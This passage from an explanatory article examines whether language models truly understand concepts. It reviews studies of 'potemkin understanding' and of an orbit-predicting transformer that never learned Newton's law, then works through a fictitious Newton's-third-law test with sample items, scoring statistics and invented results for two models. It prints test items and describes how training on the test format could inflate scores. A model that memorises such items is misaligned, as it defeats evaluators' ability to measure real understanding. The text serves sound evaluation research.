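The most important omission is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks, although they published selected mistakes that they think no person who understands the concept would make. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, makes this objection and adds that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, though its author guesses that people would do better than the models did. The reply also criticises the doubling, but then halves the generation and editing rates,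 which had not been doubled, so its figure of 20 percent for those two tasks is too low.

One definition may be too little to show understanding, so in a supplementary analysis the researchers also required several correct classifications before checking whether the model got ten more questions right. The added requirement helped only modestly, but ten out of ten is a strict standard. A model that is right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would meet it in only 35 percent of cases (0.9¹⁰).

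### Disagreeing with itself

A model may misapply a concept because it consistently follows a wrong rule or because it follows no single rule. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a new conversation whether each item it had written was an example. The incoherence score of 0.22 is also doubled, so the models contradicted themselves in about 11 percent of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32 percent and OpenAI's o3-mini in under 2 percent. A consistent model can still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only 2 percent of cases but failed more than half of the editing tasks.

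An automated test extends the idea to ordinary benchmark questions. After a model answered a question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. It also wrote versions of the answers with a subtle error and graded those. The models' grades differed from the intended verdict 31 percent of the time, and the reported figure of 0.62 is double that rate.

In the published example, Claude correctly called two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers third cousins, then marked this answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because either the answer or the grade must be mistaken, and a grader may also overlook errors. But a careless slip produces the same disagreement as a missing concept. So does a failed attempt to insert an error, since the answer stays correct and the grader is right to accept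 it. The rate is better read as a measure of how reliably a model answers and checks questions about a concept.

All these models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models can still state a rule and then not use it. Zhang found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly described the decay law of an invented world, but then calculated some quantities with ordinary physics.

### Predicting orbits without a law of force

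Conversely, a network can make excellent predictions in a field whose law it has not learned. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained those orbits by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them. Their network was a transformer, the same basic design as a language model, with 109 million parameters, but they trained it on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems rather than on text.

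The network predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with more than 99.99 percent of the variation explained. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives the size of this force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on thousands of other systems and used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them resembling Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't even depend on distance.

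As a control, the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. The search then found Newton's law in all five samples, so the search works when the predictions are good.

The control had an easier task, because the network had to infer the masses from the orbits. In the main simulation that is impossible for the planet's mass. Its acceleration is

a = F / m₂ = G m₁ / r²

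so m₂ cancels, and a heavy planet follows the same path as a light one. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known force values from each test system in the training data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits do reveal the masses, and the search again failed to find Newton's law.

They conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for that. The same fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and if those predictions follow no simple law, a search will find different formulas in different samples. The poor force predictions are better evidence that the network did not learn to use Newton's law.

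Their more general test, the *inductive bias probe*, examines how a network generalizes from very little data. The researchers create many small tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of a system, such as its masses, positions and velocities. They fine-tune the network on each task and check its predictions for new cases. A network that relies on the state should give the same prediction for cases in the same state and usually different predictions for cases in different states, but the orbit network often did the reverse.

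The probe can miss useful knowledge, as the researchers' results on the board game Othello suggest. Training a transformer on game records did not raise its score on either part of the probe. Yet when they fine-tuned it to tell which player had more pieces, it was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for an identical network that had not been trained on game records, so it had evidently learned something about the board. In a related experiment, another network often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the reconstructed board allowed exactly the right next moves, which was enough for the task the network was trained on.

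These specialised networks had never read a physics book, so their failure doesn't carry over to language models. In a small extra experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times, with the force at ten of them. The prompt called the forces only "outcomes", and the models had to fill in the rest. Someone who suspects an inverse-square law needs just one known value. In the published prompt, the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ where r² = 728.3, and at the last position r² = 656.5, so the missing force is

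2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3 / 656.5 = 3.23 × 10⁻⁵

Most of the models' predictions were poor, and the search did not recover Newton's law from them. All three models could surely have stated the law if asked, so they may not have recognised that it applied. Or they may have recognised this but taken shortcuts when writing out 450 numbers. Asking each model for its formula and for a single missing value would have distinguished between these explanations.

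## A worked design for a concept test of language models

Test makers can include such questions from the start if they know which explanations they need to tell apart. A small test on Newton's third law, built around the trolley item, shows how. The two models that take it, A and B, are fictitious, and so are their results.

### The claim and its rivals

Mislevy and Riconscente (2005), in *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, compare an assessment to a court case. The claim is that the defendant stole a red car, and the data are a witness's sighting of the defendant driving a red car shortly after the theft. The sighting supports the claim only because of a warrant, the generalisation that thieves tend to drive away in the cars they steal. There is also an alternative explanation, that a friend may have lent the defendant a different red car. Mislevy and Riconscente advise test makers to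 work out all four parts before writing any items.

Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to language models in *ECBD*. They also want benchmark makers to state which models the test is for, who will use the results, and how to interpret them. When they examined three well-known benchmarks, they found poorly defined capabilities and many unexplained design choices.

For the third-law test, the claim could be:

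> With the stated settings, this model uses Newton's third law to compare the forces that two touching bodies exert on each other, in everyday scenes described in English. It does not answer "equal" for quantities that the law doesn't make equal.

The data are the model's answers. The warrant is that a model which uses the law will get nearly all the items right, while each likely substitute for the law will produce a wrong answer on at least one item. These substitutes include a remembered answer, the template "two bodies, so equal", a student misconception and a bias toward one answer option. An alternative explanation for a wrong answer is that the model can use the law but misread the question.

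### One family of items

Mislevy and Riconscente distinguish the knowledge a test is meant to measure from additional knowledge that a task happens to require. To keep the additional knowledge to a minimum, the items below have no pictures, need at most one short calculation, and describe scenes most people know.

| Role | Text | Right answer | Answer from a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Familiar | A heavy trolley rolls along a level track and hits a light trolley that is standing still. While the two are touching, how does the force of the heavy trolley on the light one compare with the force of the light trolley on the heavy one? | equal | equal |
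| 2. Isomorphic | A ferry with its engine off drifts into an empty rowing boat. Compare the push of the rowing boat on the ferry with the push of the ferry on the rowing boat during the bump. | equal | equal |
| 3. Isomorphic | A fast football hits the front of a lorry that is rolling slowly towards it. Which pushes harder on the other while they touch, the ball or the lorry? | equal | equal |
| 4. Isomorphic | A small tug pushes a loaded barge away from a quay, and both speed up. How hard does the barge push on the tug, compared with the tug's push on the barge? | equal | equal |
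| 5. Contrast | A heavy trolley rolls along a level track and hits a light trolley that is standing still. While the two are touching, how does the size of the heavy trolley's acceleration compare with the size of the light trolley's? | larger for the light one | equal |
| 6. Contrast | A heavy trolley pushes a light trolley along a level track, and both go faster and faster. How does the force of the heavy trolley on the light one compare with the friction on the light one? | the push is larger | equal |
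| 7. Changed law | In an imaginary world, each body in a collision pushes the other with 10 newtons for every kilogram of its own mass. All other laws are the usual ones. A 4 kg trolley hits a 1 kg trolley. How many times as large as the heavy trolley's acceleration is the light trolley's? | 16 times | 4 times |
| 8. Reason | A small tug pushes a loaded barge away from a quay, and both speed up. Compare their pushes on each other and explain your answer. Would it change if both moved at a steady speed? | equal, because two bodies always push equally on each other; no change | "equal, by Newton's third law" |

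The first six items have four options: one quantity is larger, the other is larger, they are equal, or the question doesn't give enough information. The options for item 7 are "1 times", "4 times", "16 times" and "not enough information".

The design includes the football and the tug because of how students answer the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, another mechanics inventory. *Applying a resources framework to analysis* (Smith and Wittmann, 2007) discusses its questions about cars and trucks. Many students think that the heavier vehicle pushes harder, and many think that the more active one does. When a fast car hits a slower, heavier truck, these ideas give opposite answers. Some students seem to decide that the effects cancel and answer "equal", so two wrong ideas produce the right answer. Others say there isn't enough information, which *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions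 in the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation* (2020) also interprets as a sign of applying both ideas at once.

The football item can produce the same false positive, but the ferry item reveals it because the ferry is both heavier and more active. The tug item identifies students who think the forces are equal only when nothing speeds up, as well as models that answer "equal" only for collisions.

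A question about two magnets would make a poor fourth isomorphic item. In interviews described in *U-Shaped development of Newtonian concepts* (2010), some students who understood the third law failed to apply it where they couldn't see the forces. *Fluctuations in Student Understanding of Newton's 3rd Law* (2010) adapted a question about a car and trailer to electric charges but did not compare the answers directly, because the two versions were not completely isomorphic. Forces at a distance need their own families of items, and the claim here covers only bodies that touch.

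Items 5 and 6 closely follow the familiar item's wording, so a model can't infer the answer from the sentence pattern. Item 7 repeats the earlier changed-law collision with new numbers. The forces are 40 and 10 newtons, which give accelerations of 40 and 2.5 metres per second squared. Their ratio is 16, whereas the ordinary law would give 4. The control question is again which trolley pushes harder in the imaginary world.

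Item 8 doesn't count towards the score, because one template can supply both "equal" and "Newton's third law". Its last question is more useful, since a model that assumes the forces must balance should predict that a steady speed would change the answer.

The other families start from different textbook scenes, such as a hammer and a nail or a swimmer and a pool wall. A language model can draft the items, but people need to check every one. Schroeder and colleagues had models write and screen the questions for their science benchmark, and the screening rejected more than 4,400 candidates for the middle-school part alone. A former science teacher still found items that did not fully match the school standards. One of the benchmark's filters deletes questions worded almost the same as another, so it would probably delete this test's contrast items.

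### Giving the test to models and people

In the main version, a model sees each item as text in a new conversation, four times. The order of the options changes so that the right answer appears once in each position. The item counts as right if the model answers correctly in at least three of the four runs. A model that always picks the first option is right once in four runs and fails. A model with a 95 percent chance of answering correctly in each run passes an item with probability

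0.95⁴ + 4 × 0.95³ × 0.05 = 0.986

and all seven scored items with probability 0.986⁷ = 0.91. Occasional slips would therefore cost it about one family in eleven.

More runs would add little. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out an example in which a model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

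Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make answers more stable. Near zero, a model that would otherwise choose the right option 60 percent of the time chooses it nearly always, and one that would otherwise choose it 40 percent of the time almost never does. The runs then agree, but the score depends more heavily on which questions are in the test. The test makers therefore leave the temperature at its default. They also fix the reasoning setting and treat each setting of a model as a separate test taker, because turning reasoning on can remove physics errors.

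Two further versions help explain failures. One shows the scene in a drawing instead of describing it in words, and adds a control question about what the drawing shows. The other removes the answer options, so the model has to state the comparison itself. The test makers report these results separately because the claim is about scenes described in words.

People take the text version with the same wording as the models and no outside help. A half-hour session has room for about four families, or 28 items in mixed order. Ten booklets cover 40 families, and 30 people take each booklet, for a total of 300. Unlike a model in a new conversation, people remember earlier items. Comparing the first item each person sees from a family with the later ones would show how much remembering helps.

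The test makers need physics graduates as well as students in the comparison group, to check that people who know the law pass. On one third-law question of the Force Concept Inventory, *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants* (2013) reports that 74 percent of students were wrong before a course and 40 percent afterwards, nearly all of them choosing the same wrong option. If the familiar items are about as hard, students who have taken such a course could pass at most about 60 percent of the families.

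*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests for changes in a model's tendencies, provides two checks on the procedure. The first compares two samples of answers from the same model, so any significant difference is a false alarm. The second uses a case with a known effect, which here could be a model instructed to answer "equal" to every question about two bodies. If that model passes any family, there is a fault in the items or the marking.

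The items are private, but testing a company's chatbot reveals them to the company. After each round, the test makers therefore retire and publish 20 of the 40 families and write 20 new ones. If later models do better on the families that stayed in use than on the new ones, some items have probably leaked. This check is weak because, with 20 families in each group and a pass rate near one half, it would reliably detect only gaps of about 44 percentage points or more.

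Students can practise on an open collection of items without spoiling it. Liu and colleagues argue that memorising their banks of isomorphic physics problems takes more effort than learning the physics. That protection doesn't extend to models, because a few hundred more texts add a negligible amount to their training.

### Two models with the same average

Models A and B each take 40 families, or 280 scored items, and each gets 224 right.

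| | Familiar | Isomorphic | Contrast | Changed law | All items | Families passed whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 32 of 40 | 96 of 120 | 64 of 80 | 32 of 40 | 80% | 28 of 40 |
| Model B | 40 of 40 | 118 of 120 | 50 of 80 | 16 of 40 | 80% | 10 of 40 |

A model passes a whole family only if it gets all seven items right, the same rule that *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* applies to sets of edited examples. Smith and Wittmann give a good reason for this rule. Three questions on the mechanics inventory are about a coin tossed into the air, and the right answer to each is a constant downward force. A student who thinks the force vanishes at the top because the coin stops there would get two of the three right while badly misunderstanding what happens when motion reverses. They therefore give credit only when all three answers are right, and they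 recommend the same for three of the collision questions.

*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) shows that average accuracy reveals little about how many whole sets a model gets right. In results re-analysed there, one system was right on 55 percent of the examples and another, on a different task, on 40 percent, yet both passed about 17 percent of the pairs. An invented model with 80 percent accuracy gives 56 wrong answers. It would pass 32 families if those answers were all in eight families, none if every family contained at least one, and about eight if they fell at random.

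Model A's 28 is close to the maximum. Model B's 10 is close to the random figure, but nearly all its errors are on the contrast and changed-law items. Johnson and Marasović's measure can't detect this pattern because it assumes that all items are equally hard, so the test makers also have to report the results for each type of item.

The next table shows how the two models did on the same families.

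| Number of families | Items right, Model A | Items right, Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 18 | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

Only Model A passed 20 families (18 + 2), and only Model B passed two. The paired difference in the share of families passed is

(20 − 2) / 40 = 0.45

To find its standard error, count +1 for a family that only A passed, −1 for one that only B passed, and 0 for the rest. The squares of these values add up to 22, so

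standard error = √[(22 − 40 × 0.45²) / (39 × 40)] = 0.094

and the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.45 ± 1.96 × 0.094, or from 26 to 64 percentage points.

The difference in average accuracy is zero, but it also has a margin of error. The squared differences in the table add up to 204, which gives

√[204 / (39 × 40)] / 7 = 0.052

and a margin of about 10 points either way. Treating the 280 items as independent, and ignoring that both models answered the same ones, would give 6.6 points. Miller found that allowing for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only a tenth on another reading test.

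The intervals for each model's share of families need some care too. The usual formula relies on a normal approximation, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that it makes intervals too narrow when a test is small. In the extreme case, a model that passes 40 of 40 families would have a margin of error of zero. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for a share p of n families is

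[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives 55 to 82 percent for Model A, 14 to 40 percent for Model B, and 91 to 100 percent for a model that passes every family.

The paired interval above also uses the normal approximation, so an exact test is a useful check. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a free program for comparing models, uses the exact form of McNemar's test when two models disagree on fewer than 25 items. Here they disagree on 22 families. If each model were equally likely to be the one that passed, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 2 would occur with probability

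2 × (1 + 22 + 231) / 2²² = 0.0001

### How many families a 10-point gap requires

Forty families are enough for a gap of 45 points but not for one of 10. Suppose the test makers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap δ in the share of families passed, and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If d is the share of families on which exactly one of the two models passes, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

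n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (d − δ²) / δ² = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

For δ = 0.10, the number of families is:

| Families on which only one model passes | Families needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 150 |
| 30% | 228 |
| 40% | 307 |
| 50% | 385 |

Models that fail the same families are therefore easier to compare. A and B disagree on 55 percent of the families, and detecting a 10-point gap between two models that disagree that often would take 424 families. With 40 families and disagreement on half of them, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect is about 29 points.

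Comparing models on average accuracy takes fewer families. If the differences vary as much as those between A and B, 84 families would be enough to detect a 10-point gap. A researcher who treated the items as independent would calculate 252 items, or 36 families, which is too few. But A and B look identical on average accuracy, so a test that used only this measure would miss the difference it is meant to find.

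A few hundred families on the third law may be more than anyone can write. Textbooks use a limited stock of scenes, and the 300th family would probably resemble several earlier ones. The families would no longer be independent, and the calculation would overstate the test's precision. The test makers can settle for detecting large gaps, or they can write 40 families for each of ten concepts and average the differences. Averaging gives more precision, but the result is then about mechanics in general, and a model could still fail to understand the third law.

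### Matching results to explanations

| Alternative explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model remembers the answers. | It does as well on new families as on those that stayed in use. |
| It answers "equal" for any two bodies. | It gets the contrast items right in families where it gets the familiar item right. |
| It answers "equal" for collisions only. | It gets the tug item right as well. |
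| It thinks heavier or more active bodies push harder. | It gets the ferry, football and tug items right. |
| It thinks the forces must balance. | It gets the tug item right and says that a steady speed would change nothing. |
| It prefers one position among the options. | It is right in at least three of the four orders. |
| It knows the law but misreads the item. | It gets the control questions right and still fails, with and without options. |

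Model B's results fit the template "two bodies, so equal". It got the familiar item right in all 30 of the families it failed, while Model A did so in only 4 of the 12 it failed. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce about 10 "equal" answers in Model B's 30 errors on contrast items. If 27 of those errors were "equal", a general difficulty with harder questions would not explain them. If Model B also correctly identifies which trolley accelerates more when the same force acts on each separately, the collision scene causes its errors.

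Model A's failures need another explanation, because they are as common on familiar items as on the others and occur together in 12 families. The test makers should look for what those families share. Suppose most involve ropes or water. If Model A also misses the control questions about who is pulling what, it has trouble understanding the scenes. If it gets the control questions right, it doesn't apply the law in such scenes, and the test makers would have to exclude those scenes from the claim or reject the claim for this model.

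### Training on the format

A company could generate thousands of such families and train a model on them. The model might then learn four narrow rules:

- If the question compares the forces of two bodies on each other, answer "equal".
- If it compares accelerations, choose the lighter body.
- If it compares a push with friction while something speeds up, choose the push.
- If forces are proportional to mass, square the ratio of the masses.

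These rules pass every family of this design, including families with scenes the model has never met. New objects and new wording don't help, since training on semantic duplicates of half a benchmark can raise the score just as much on the other half. The replacement schedule therefore has to include new types of contrast item. One could be:

> Three trolleys of equal mass stand in a row, touching, on a track without friction. Someone pushes the back one, and all three speed up together. How does the force of the back trolley on the middle one compare with the force of the middle trolley on the front one?

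The back trolley's push is twice the middle one's because it accelerates two trolleys instead of one. If each trolley has mass m and acceleration a, the forces are 2ma and ma. The question resembles one about a third-law pair, but its two forces act on different bodies in the same direction. A model with the four rules would probably answer "equal".

Suppose a model passes 90 percent of the families in their published form and 45 percent when this type of item replaces item 5. If physics graduates do equally well on both forms, the drop is evidence that the model learned the format. If the model's score does not drop, the model may understand the concept or may have learned a longer list of rules, and only further new types of item could distinguish these possibilities. Each type is fully reliable only once for a company's models, because using it shows the company what it looks like. The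 test makers should therefore run the new type last, after they have finalized the settings and the scoring.
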